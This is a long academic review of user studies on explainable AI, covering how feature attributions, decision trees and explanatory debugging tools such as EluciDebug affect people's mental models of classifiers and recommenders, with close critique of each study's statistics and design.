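$$z(X)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(X)\neq g(X)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(X)=g(X)\end{cases}$$

A person has an approximation of each, written $f^H$, $g^H$ and $z^H$. Forward simulation is meant to measure how well $g^H$ matches $g$. Chen and colleagues call a task an emulation task if people already know the right answers, so that $f^H=f$, as when they recognize the topic of a post. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't already know the right answers.

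It follows that a person who answers an emulation task with $f^H$ instead of $g^H$ goes wrong only where $z=1$, and so scores exactly as high as the system's accuracy. People who are less than perfect at the task can still do well. If a person is right with probability $h$, the system is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-way question with probability

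$$ah+(1-a)(1-h)$$

If a participant and a model are each 90% accurate on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time. A study that reported 82% accuracy in forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output, might therefore have measured only the participants' ability to do the task themselves.

Chen and colleagues then use causal diagrams to ask what an explanation can add if it comes from $g$ alone and the person has no knowledge of the task. When the output is hidden, the explanation can improve $g^H$, because it provides information about $g$ that the input does not. By their second theorem, the explanation cannot improve $f^H$ or $z^H$ further when the output is visible, because it doesn't depend on the right answer once the input and the system are fixed.

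In one thought experiment, an alien who knows no human language sees "basketball" highlighted in an article. The alien can learn that the classifier associates this string with sports, but not whether the association is correct. A person can object to a classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" only because they already know that message headers have nothing to do with religion.

This matters for studies that show people the system's output and measure whether they accept or correct it. Success depends on knowledge of the task as well as of the system, so it does not measure the mental model alone. However, the second theorem may be too strong as a claim about spotting errors. Attribution bars that nearly cancel out show that the decision was close. Someone who knows that close decisions are more often wrong could use this to identify likely errors without knowing anything about the subject.

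Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they present as supporting evidence and not as a direct test of the theorems. They asked 242 people to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, an invented system's prediction, and which of the two features the system treated as important. For 106 participants, the features were named "A" and "B". This group agreed with the system 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

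Of the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the system highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. When a prediction contradicted their beliefs, they agreed 22.1% of the time with education highlighted and 25.0% with age highlighted. These participants judged the system mostly by whether it gave the answer they expected, since changing the prediction shifted agreement by 59 to 69 points, while changing the explanation shifted it by 7 at most.

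Researchers have limited the influence of prior knowledge in several ways. Hase and Bansal balanced their test so that the system was right on half the questions and wrong on the other half, so somebody who solves the task perfectly scores only 50% at predicting the system. But the score no longer shows how well people would predict the system in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. In a preliminary study for *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". Baer and colleagues used curves with no familiar meaning. Such tasks isolate what people learn from the explanation, but they remove knowledge that people would normally use to interpret it.

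### Placebo explanations

People may predict a system more accurately after seeing explanations even if the content of the explanations didn't help them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's accuracy in a phase without explanations with their accuracy in a later phase with them, so some of the difference may come from practice. A separate group that never sees explanations controls for practice, but not for the extra time and attention that a chart may prompt. A group that sees placebo explanations, which look real but contain no information about the system, controls for practice as well as the extra time and attention.

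In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used such a placebo with 796 people recruited online. Participants made ten comparisons between two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The final test used New York listings, on which the New York model did better.

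Each participant saw bar charts from one of four sources: SHAP, ridge regression, lasso regression (both are kinds of linear regression), or random numbers. All the charts had the same style, so participants could not identify the random ones by appearance. Some participants saw a "dense" version of the listings, with 19 numeric features, all filled in, and others saw a "sparse" version with eight additional features. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

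| Listings | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Sparse | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Overall | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

Overall, people did slightly better with random bars than with bars from either kind of regression. On the sparse listings, they scored 69.5% with SHAP and 60.2% with random bars, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. More than half of SHAP's advantage over guessing therefore also occurred with meaningless bars.

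Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown random bars ignored the instructions and chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them. This strategy gives the right answer for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which is close to the observed accuracies of 60.2% and 49.5%. They note that only another experiment could confirm this explanation.

The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show what people would have done with no explanation at all. A random chart could also distract people from useful information, in which case a real explanation might do better than the placebo and still be worse than nothing. And choosing the more accurate of two models is different from predicting what either one will output, so the results are better evidence of the need for a placebo than of how accurate anyone's mental model was.

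### When people rate their own understanding

Users' ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect, but people often overestimate how well they understand complex things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain how a device worked.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in users of SHAP explanations. The system used a random forest (here, 100 decision trees that vote) to estimate the risk that a borrower would default, based on seven features. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests in which red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked values that lowered it. They could also load more requests and test ones they made up. Forty people took part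 with a moderator watching by video, and 107 took part online without one.

Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 1 meant knowing which features the system used, and 7 meant knowing how much each feature value mattered and how the features interacted. After exploring the explanations, participants wrote an account of how the system worked, took a test of eight questions and then saw their results. The online group also rated its understanding before seeing any explanations. The average ratings were:

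| Stage | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel more knowledgeable, but its final rating was lower than the one it gave before seeing the explanations. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated themselves lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. Writing an account was enough to lower the moderated group's average rating. The online group, which spent less time on every task, hardly lowered its ratings until it saw the results.

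The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66. Six questions offered five ranges of risk and two offered three loans, so guessing would average about 1.9. Participants had learned something, but not much. Counting correct answers is a little strict, since an answer in the neighbouring range scored the same as one at the opposite end. On average, answers were 1.07 steps from the correct one in the moderated group and 1.22 in the online group, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

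Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the online group became more accurate as its confidence initially rose. The study also had no group that took the same test without seeing explanations. Such a group might have lowered its ratings of its own understanding just as much after learning its test scores. The results are good evidence that users overrate their understanding after seeing SHAP scores, but weaker evidence that the SHAP scores cause this.

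Part of the difficulty may be that people mean different things by "understanding". Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire about a narrower concept, how well users feel they can predict a system. Users rate six statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the score is the average of the six ratings. Two statements are about prediction in general, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Two are about whether the user has seen enough of the system's behaviour, and two are about whether that behaviour has a consistent pattern and recognizable reasons.

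Schuff and colleagues began with 60 statements and reduced them with the help of six experts and interviews with 25 members of the public. They then showed each of 200 people one of five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Answers to the final six statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). Scores differed significantly for six of the ten possible pairs of versions. This suggests the scale detects differences in how predictable a system seems, at least when they are large.

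In a second study, another 200 people saw 20 outputs of a program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive by adding up a score for each word. They then predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Their ratings alone were almost no guide to how accurately they predicted the output. The correlation between the two was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ratings did predict accuracy in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time and other factors. In that model, greater trust was associated with lower accuracy, although people who trusted the program more also tended to find it more predictable.

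Among participants who saw explanations of the program's outputs, those shown heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than those shown bar charts, but Schuff and colleagues found no effect of the format on how accurately participants predicted it. With random noise added to the word scores, people predicted the program less accurately but did not rate it as less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews, which they could not do with the abstract shapes. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, which was enough to detect the fall in accuracy but may have been too few to detect a modest fall in ratings.

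## Sound explanations and complete explanations

An explanation can give a user an inaccurate mental model by including something false or by leaving something out. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues distinguished these faults using two terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness. A logical system is sound if it can derive only true statements, and complete if it can derive all of them. An explanation's soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of it is true of the learned system. Its completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which it describes all of that system.

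Suppose the mail filter was trained on a baseball folder with three times as many messages as the hockey folder, so the odds of hockey start at 1 to 3. A new message contains only one word from the filter's vocabulary, "canadian", which doubles the odds to 2 to 3. The probability of hockey is then 40%, so the filter predicts baseball. A display that highlights "canadian" as evidence for hockey is sound, because the word did count towards hockey. It is incomplete because it leaves out the folder sizes, which outweighed the word. A user who sees only the highlight may conclude that the filter gives "canadian" too little weight. Raising the word's bar might correct the prediction for this message, but the baseball folder would still be three times as large.

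An explanation can also mention every factor a system uses but be wrong about how the system combines them. Suppose the display shows both the word and the folder sizes, with a note that the filter follows the strongest piece of evidence. That rule correctly predicts baseball here, since the folder sizes favour baseball by 3 to 1 and "canadian" favours hockey by only 2 to 1. If the message contained a second hockey word of the same strength, the rule would still predict baseball, but the filter would multiply the odds (1/3 × 2 × 2) and favour hockey by 4 to 3.

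Designers often give up some soundness or completeness to keep an explanation short. In the EluciDebug paper, Kulesza and colleagues give the examples of explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree, which reduces soundness, and showing only ten of a model's 10,000 features, which reduces completeness. LIME reduces both, because its linear rule is simpler than the system it explains and covers a limited number of words.

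Sometimes the caption determines which fault an explanation has. Highlighting the word "canadian" is sound under the caption "evidence for hockey" but not under "why this message is in the baseball folder".

Some researchers use "completeness" differently, to mean the summation property. In the "power play" example, the SHAP scores of 0.15 and 0.25 add up to the whole difference between the starting value and the prediction. But they don't show that the two words count for much more together than apart, so they are an incomplete description of the filter.

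### The parts of a fuller explanation

To make explanations more complete in a systematic way, Kulesza and colleagues used a list of "intelligibility types" by Lim and Dey, who had studied what people want to know about applications that respond to their surroundings. Each type answers a different question about a system. Five of them matter most here:

| Type | Question | Answer for the "canadian" message |
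|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information can the system use? | The words it knows and the folder sizes |
| Model | How does it reach decisions in general? | It multiplies the folder odds by a ratio for each word |
| Why | What led to this output? | Folder sizes favour baseball by 3 to 1, "canadian" favours hockey by 2 to 1 |
| Certainty | How confident is it? | 60% for baseball |
| What if | What would it do with another input? | A second "canadian" would move the message to hockey, at 57% |

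A feature attribution is a "why" explanation. Even with a perfect one, users must still work out the general procedure themselves, as the office workers in Tullio and colleagues' study had to. But the number of types in an explanation is only a rough measure of its completeness. For example, including the 60% figure adds a type to the explanation of this message but doesn't show how the filter arrived at that figure.

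### Four ways to explain a song

The 2013 experiment used a working music recommender. Each of the 17 participants named five artists for a playlist. The program searched the records of about 200,000 Last.fm listeners for the 15 with the closest taste and picked 20 artists they played. It then trained 100 decision trees for that participant on 1,500 songs popular with similar listeners and 1,500 popular with dissimilar ones. The trees voted on 500 songs by the recommended artists, based on features such as tempo, energy and key. The participant heard up to eight of the songs predicted with the most certainty.

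Kulesza and colleagues gave participants explanations on paper. To vary soundness, they changed the sheet that explained why the program had chosen a song. The most sound version described the 100 trees, a less sound version described a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound described a decision stump, a tree with only one feature. To vary completeness, they changed how many similar listeners the explanations showed and whether they included the program's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process (the "model" type).

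| Group | People | Song explanation | Listeners shown | Certainty | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | 4 | 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | 4 | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

All four groups also had a full list of the features the recommender could use. The labels are relative, since the sheet about the 100 trees was incomplete, showing only a random sample of four.

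After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it, and participants completed a questionnaire at the end. They earned credit for naming features the program used, for knowing that it found artists through similar listeners, and for knowing that it combined several features to choose songs. They lost credit for naming features it did not use or for describing the process wrongly. The final score was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

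This score depends partly on how much a person says. Someone who makes ten correct statements and five incorrect ones scores the same as someone who makes five correct statements and no incorrect ones, though the second person's mental model is simpler and more accurate.

### What the participants understood

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, the group given sound and complete explanations had three of the top four scores, and most of the medium group were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. On the final questionnaire, only people with sound and complete explanations correctly described how the program chose songs, and only one of them made any incorrect statement. Nobody understood the recommender perfectly, and the highest score was 8.4.

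The eight people with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 mentions of valid features and 4.6 of invalid ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the other nine. The researchers recorded each kind of remark at most once per song, so these figures reflect how often people talked about features, not how many different features they knew. It is unclear why completeness would have had this effect, since everyone had the same list of features. The flow chart may have helped people make sense of the list, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

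The evidence is more direct for how the program chose artists. More participants understood this as the explanations became more complete, and half of those who referred to the flow chart described the process correctly, a higher proportion than for any other sheet. Certainty seems to have contributed little, since only two people mentioned it, once each.

People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. The two groups that received the 100-tree sheets averaged 7.0 expressions of uncertainty or requests for more information, compared with 3.3 in the other groups. One participant from the sound-but-incomplete group was still "trying to grasp and understand this whole thing" at the end of the study.

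Unsound explanations had a different drawback. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from participants who saw stumps, one of whom couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets and energy never did. These participants were right that the explanations were too simple, but they underrated the explanations' completeness. People in all groups hardly distinguished soundness from completeness, and their ratings of accuracy and coverage differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale.

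Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant, after reading the full list of features several times, asked whether it considered lyrics. A complete list rules out lyrics only for readers who believe it is complete, and most were not convinced. When asked whether the explanations included every important detail, participants gave an average rating of 13 out of 21, although the sound-and-complete group averaged 18.

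### Whether completeness mattered more

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness was more important than soundness. They called the study qualitative, and 17 people are too few to settle the question. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance that a particular group of four would take at least three of the top four places is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{13}{1}+\binom{4}{4}}{\binom{17}{4}}=\frac{53}{2380}\approx 2.2\%$$

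The researchers had predicted that a different group would win. If they had predicted this one, the result would be fairly strong evidence, but the chance that at least one of the four groups would do so well is about 12%.

Another problem is that less sound explanations tended to be more complete, because no group had explanations that were low on both qualities. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between soundness and completeness across the 17 participants is −0.45. This affects the finding that fewer people understood the choice of artists as soundness increased. Everyone in the group with the least sound explanations had the flow chart that described this choice, but only half of those with the soundest explanations did.

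Comparing groups that differed in only one quality is fairer. Among people who saw the 100 trees, those with complete explanations did much better than those with incomplete ones, which supports the case for completeness. Among people with complete explanations, those who saw the 100 trees did better than those who saw stumps, so soundness seems to have helped too. The complete-but-unsound group had the second-highest average, which suggests that the stumps hurt them less than the missing information hurt the sound-but-incomplete group.

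That second place is more impressive given the scoring, which counted describing a single path through a decision tree as an error, so people who believed an unsound sheet could lose credit for repeating it. But soundness and completeness have no common unit. Replacing 100 trees with a stump may be a larger or smaller change than removing a flow chart, and a different choice of sheets could have reversed the order.

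Soundness was also confounded with difficulty. The 100-tree sheet gave ranges of values for up to seven song features in each of four trees, while the stump sheet gave one range for one feature. A poor result with the longer sheet might mean only that people found it hard to read. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) mentions an experiment on predicted house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people simulated a model less accurately when the explanation was longer. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of a system that recognizes activities in video, points out that a true explanation may not mean anything to its reader.

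Kulesza and colleagues suspected that the difficult 100-tree song sheets drew attention away from the other explanations. People with these sheets consulted them during an average of 7.6 songs, compared with 6.3 for people with stumps, and went back to earlier sheets more often. They looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the stump group. However, only half of them had a flow chart. If the 0.8 average includes the half without one, those with a flow chart looked at it about 1.6 times, which would undermine the idea that they neglected it.

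To separate the effects of soundness from those of difficulty, researchers would have to make explanations less true without making them shorter or easier. For example, one version of the stump sheet could show the feature that mattered most to the trees, and another could show one that hardly mattered. In 2026, Baer and colleagues came closer to such a test by setting the correctness of an explanation at four levels.

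### Later tests of the distinction

Few researchers studied the question at first. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that most studies had not varied the quality of explanations and that few had looked at mental models directly.

In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) varied something close to soundness in the 2013 sense. They asked 57 psychology students to learn how an AI sorted wines into two regions based on seven measurements. Some students had a decision tree, one to three levels deep, that approximated the AI, and others had no tree. All the students classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without it.

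Students with a tree were clearly more accurate than those without one, but the depth of the tree made very little difference to accuracy. Those with the deepest tree took about three times as long to decide as those with the shallowest, and rated their understanding and their trust in the AI more highly. Students whose tree had one or two levels generally trusted the AI less than students who had no explanation, which fits the distrust of stumps in the music study.

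Soundness may still affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar scores to a ceiling effect, in which students with even the simplest tree did so well that they had little room to improve. That tree must have been a good guide to this particular AI. A one-question tree would be a worse guide to a system that relied on combinations of features, and the deeper trees might have had a clearer advantage there. The deeper trees also showed more of the features, so they may have been more complete as well as more sound.

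In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues kept soundness constant and studied how people interpret what explanations leave out. Their 200 participants saw explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of chronic disease, both simple enough for the explanations to be exactly true. The explanations were a chart of global feature importance, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual (a change to the person's measurements that would have led to a low-risk prediction), and the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

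For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance chart showed how much each measurement mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a statement said that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, the right answer was therefore "cannot infer".

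Participants were better at judging statements that the explanations could settle than at recognizing when the explanations gave too little information. They understood the importance chart and the two-feature map best, but also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. The model itself was harder to understand, but fewer participants drew unfounded conclusions from it. Participants who drew an unfounded conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they could not tell.

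Some of these errors may have come from general knowledge. People who know that a high body mass index is a risk factor for diabetes might answer "true" without having misread the chart. Xuan and colleagues also had to write different statements for each type of explanation, so some of the differences between types may reflect harder questions. Even so, the result adds to the evidence from the music study. An incomplete explanation leaves a gap in the user's mental model, and users often fill it with guesses that they mistake for part of the explanation.

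### Adding detail without overwhelming people

If incomplete explanations mislead people and fuller ones are harder to read, designers could let users choose how much they see. Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Is More Always Better?* with a program that recommended tweets to researchers based on their publications. The basic explanation highlighted the user's interests in the tweet, the intermediate one showed how similar each interest was to each of the tweet's keywords, and the advanced one showed the algorithm's steps. They classified the intermediate explanation as sounder than the basic one but equally complete, and the advanced one as both sounder and more complete.

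Of the 31 participants, 23 said it was helpful to be able to choose, and nine thought the advanced version might be too much for an ordinary user. Surprisingly, participants who enjoy demanding thought were less satisfied with the advanced version than those who don't. Their comments suggest that they objected to its content more than its length. It gave more information about the algorithm but less about the specific tweet, because it used example values and looked the same for every tweet.

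Chatti and colleagues asked only for opinions of the explanations, so the study does not show which version led to the most accurate mental models. The differences between types of user are also uncertain. The analysis covered six personal characteristics and seven goals, giving 42 interactions with the level of detail. Six were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two.

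Another option is to build up a full explanation in stages. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) does this for explanations that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Users first learn a set of weights for typical cases, then see a few adjustments to those weights for unusual cases. In the mail filter, users might learn one weight for "canadian" and a correction to it for messages from a particular mailing list. This is meant to describe the system more faithfully than a single set of weights could, without making users memorize a separate explanation for every case.

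*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested the order of presentation separately from the amount of information. Thirty-two people read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool, either as a summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps, and then wrote critiques of the tool. Detailed information in steps led to the best critiques, with a mental workload similar to that of the summaries. The same information all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. Participants found the summaries more comfortable to read.

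The groups were still small, with about eight people per condition, and people can critique training data well without an accurate model of how a system reaches its predictions. But the experiment separates the amount of information from the difficulty of taking it in, which Kulesza and colleagues had to vary together. If the same pattern held for feature attributions, the trouble people had with the 100 trees in 2013 would be a reason to present sound explanations more gradually, not to replace them with stumps.

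## Explanations for finding and correcting a program's mistakes

People usually correct a mail filter by moving a message to the right folder. This gives the filter another training example but doesn't show which part of the message mattered. If Alice moves her colleague Bob's message about a hockey match to her sports folder, the filter may learn to associate sports with hockey, or with Bob. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the features that drove a prediction and the user corrects those features, for example by deleting a word, adding one or changing how much it counts. To do this well, users need to spot what is wrong with the explanation and predict how an edit will affect other messages.

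Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues describe an early version of the approach in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification* (2011). Users could ask why the program would file a message in a certain folder and then edit the answer. The group's previous experiments had shown that even simple corrections to features could make a classifier more accurate, but that some users' corrections made it worse.

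### Teaching people how a recommender works

Explanatory debugging is based on the assumption that people who understand a system better can control it better. In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues tested this assumption with a human teacher instead of automatic explanations. Their 62 participants used AuPair, an internet radio program that chose songs by artists similar to one the listener had named. Listeners could rate a song, complain that it was too mellow, or ask the program to prefer or avoid music that matched certain descriptions.

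All participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use AuPair. Thirty of them also had a 15-minute lesson on how it worked, including how it compared artists using the words people wrote about them. A listener who knows this can work out that a rare word like "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one like "oldies". They all then used AuPair on their own for five days.

The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions about how to steer the program, weighting each answer by the participant's confidence. The group with the longer lesson scored significantly higher on the first and last days. Neither group's score changed significantly in between, so the group with the shorter lesson had learned little from five days of use. Its average confidence in its account of how AuPair worked still rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the other group's fell from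 5.6 to 5.3.

The evidence that understanding improved control is much weaker. Only the listener can judge a personal radio station, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether adjusting the program had been worth the effort. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants with better mental models did not give clearly higher ratings on either question. Ratings were weakly related to how much a participant's understanding had *improved* over the five days, which accounted for 7% of the variation in whether people found the effort worthwhile and 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The satisfaction result fell just short of statistical significance.

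Adjusting the program might also have improved people's understanding, rather than the reverse. Kulesza and colleagues thought this less likely because the number of adjustments was correlated with improvement only in the group with the longer lesson (0.39, versus 0.01 in the other group). But with about 30 people in each group, a difference that large between the correlations could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.13). The 2015 EluciDebug paper cites this study as evidence that control increases with the quality of a user's mental model, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

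### Four versions of a prototype

Kulesza and colleagues' 2010 paper, which opened with interviews of nine students, also describes AutoCoder, a prototype designed from the students' answers. AutoCoder assigned the same four labels to segments of a transcript. Once a user had labelled three segments, it predicted labels for the rest and listed the features that most influenced each prediction. Users could delete a feature or add one by highlighting words, including combinations such as a question mark in one segment followed by "OK" in the next. A black dot marked every prediction that had changed after the user's last action.

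All four versions of AutoCoder had these functions. They differed in what else they showed:

| Version | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Logic | Notes about absent features; a count of the segments each feature could affect |
| Outputs | A pie chart of the probability of each label; bars comparing how often the user and the program had chosen each label |
| Logic and outputs | All of the above |

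Each of the 74 participants used two versions, with a different transcript for each. The researchers then compared two programs for each transcript, one that learned only from the participant's labels and one that also used the participant's corrections to features. They scored both with F1, a measure that combines precision (how many of the segments given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the segments that deserve a label get it):

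$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The corrections raised F1 by 18% on average with the outputs version. They made no significant difference with the other three versions, where many of them made the program worse.

The average gain was 18%, but individual results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. If equal numbers of people used each version, the largest gain alone contributed about 5.5 of the 18 percentage points. The significance test used ranks, so one extreme value cannot account for the statistically significant result, but the typical gain may have been well below 18%.

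It is also unclear why the outputs version worked when the version with both kinds of information did not, since both had the same charts. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the extra displays confused people into making harmful corrections. The charts also had drawbacks. One participant used the pie chart to choose a label when undecided, which would reinforce the program's errors. Another favoured some labels because they wanted to "teach the computer to be equal".

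Participants particularly disliked the notes about absent features, such as one saying that a segment without a question mark was more likely to have a certain label. One participant called them "very confusing". SHAP scores can also count a missing word as evidence, such as the +0.416 towards hockey for a message that doesn't contain "inning", so they may cause the same confusion.

The experiment compares different additions to a basic attribution. Even the control version listed the most influential features, so the experiment doesn't show whether people correct a program better with attributions than without them.

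### How EluciDebug turns an explanation into a control

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug so that users could correct the mail filter through the same display that explained it. For each word in a message, the program divides the word's probability in the folder it favours, $c_1$, by its probability in the other folder, $c_2$, taking account of the number of times $f_n$ that it occurs:

$$\left(\frac{\Pr(w_n\mid c_1)}{\Pr(w_n\mid c_2)}\right)^{f_n}$$

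The result sets the size of the word in the "Why" panel, and the favoured folder sets its colour. The word "canadian", with a ratio of 2 and three mentions, would therefore appear as large as "inning", with a ratio of 8 and one mention.

The bars in the "Important words" panel show the probabilities themselves, which the classifier estimates as

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

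Here $F_{nc}$ is the number of times word $n$ occurs in the training messages for folder $c$. The smoothing term $p_{nc}$, normally 1, has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word. When a user drags a bar up, EluciDebug increases $p_{nc}$.

In the filter worked out by hand, "canadian" had five real occurrences in the hockey folder and two in the baseball folder, giving a ratio of (5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2. If the user drags the word's hockey bar up until its smoothing term rises from 1 to 13, the ratio becomes (5 + 13)/(2 + 1) = 6, ignoring a small change in the folder totals. The message with one "canadian" and one "inning" then has hockey odds of 1.5 × 6 × 1/8 = 1.125, so its probability of hockey rises from 27% to 53% and it moves to the hockey folder. The edit also raises the probability of hockey for every other message that mentions "canadian", whether or not the user wants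 this.

If the number of imaginary occurrences stayed at 13, they would matter less as the user labelled more messages, so EluciDebug keeps them in proportion to the real ones. If the word's real count in the hockey folder grew from 5 to 50, the imaginary count would grow from 13 to 130.

Kulesza and colleagues simplified the classifier rather than the explanation, so that the list of words would be readable without hiding any. They did not want to show more than 50 words, and their tests found that the classifier did no better with 50 than with 10. EluciDebug therefore starts with the ten words that best distinguish the folders and uses others only if the user adds them. Before adding a word, users can check how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows show which predictions have become more or less certain, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folders. An undo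 button reverses any edit to the words.

### What EluciDebug users learned

Of the 77 participants, 40 used EluciDebug and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. None had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Both versions started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The EluciDebug group labelled an average of 47 messages, against 182 in the control group. EluciDebug participants also added an average of 34.5 words, made 18.3 adjustments to words and removed 8.2 words, including 7.4 of the original ten.

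The researchers then tested participants' mental models with an imaginary classifier that had learned from three messages about swimming and tennis. Participants read these messages, predicted the topic of 12 new ones and gave a reason for each prediction. A grader who didn't know which version each participant had used gave up to two points for each reason. The grader ignored the predictions because participants could guess them. The topic of each new message depended on an obvious word, a subtle word (one that appeared in the training messages but that people wouldn't normally associate with the topic) or the number of training messages about each sport.

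| What decided the topic | Maximum | Control | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Class ratios (folder sizes) | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

(The control group's parts add up to 10.1, not 10.4, which is too large a gap for rounding but doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The EluciDebug group's total score was 52% higher than the control group's, and about three quarters of the difference came from questions about subtle words. But during the test, only the EluciDebug group had an "Important words" chart for the imaginary classifier. Leakage is a serious problem for the questions about subtle words because the chart listed the words that answered them. The chart did not answer the questions about folder sizes, and the groups did not differ significantly on those.

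The chart may not explain the whole difference. Both groups had the three training messages, so control participants could have found the subtle words in them if they had known that any word might count. Many EluciDebug users had probably learned this, but the test did not measure how well they could apply it without the chart.

Most people in both groups answered none of the questions about folder sizes correctly. This is more surprising for the EluciDebug group, whose "Why" panel had displayed the sizes for half an hour. They possibly missed them because the folders started out equal, so their sizes at first had no effect on any prediction. Users with very uneven folders would have had more reason to notice the bar graph.

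### Whether understanding produced better classifiers

By the end, the EluciDebug group's classifiers had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group. Each action by an EluciDebug user, whether labelling a message or editing a word, also improved the classifier about twice as much. But the control group's classifiers could use only ten words at a time, while EluciDebug users had expanded theirs to about 36. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the result reversed:

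| Words the classifier could use | Control | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Ten selected words, or the user's own list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The control group had labelled almost four times as many messages, but the ten-word limit had prevented the classifier from learning much from them. With the same number of actions, control participants never did better than EluciDebug users in either condition. Editing features is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as when Alice creates a new folder. For someone with many messages that are quick to label, the best option may be a classifier that uses too many words to display.

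Kulesza and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.28 between participants' mental-model scores and their classifiers' F1 scores. They take this as evidence that participants benefited from understanding the system. But they calculated the correlation across both groups, and the EluciDebug group did better on both measures, so a correlation would appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

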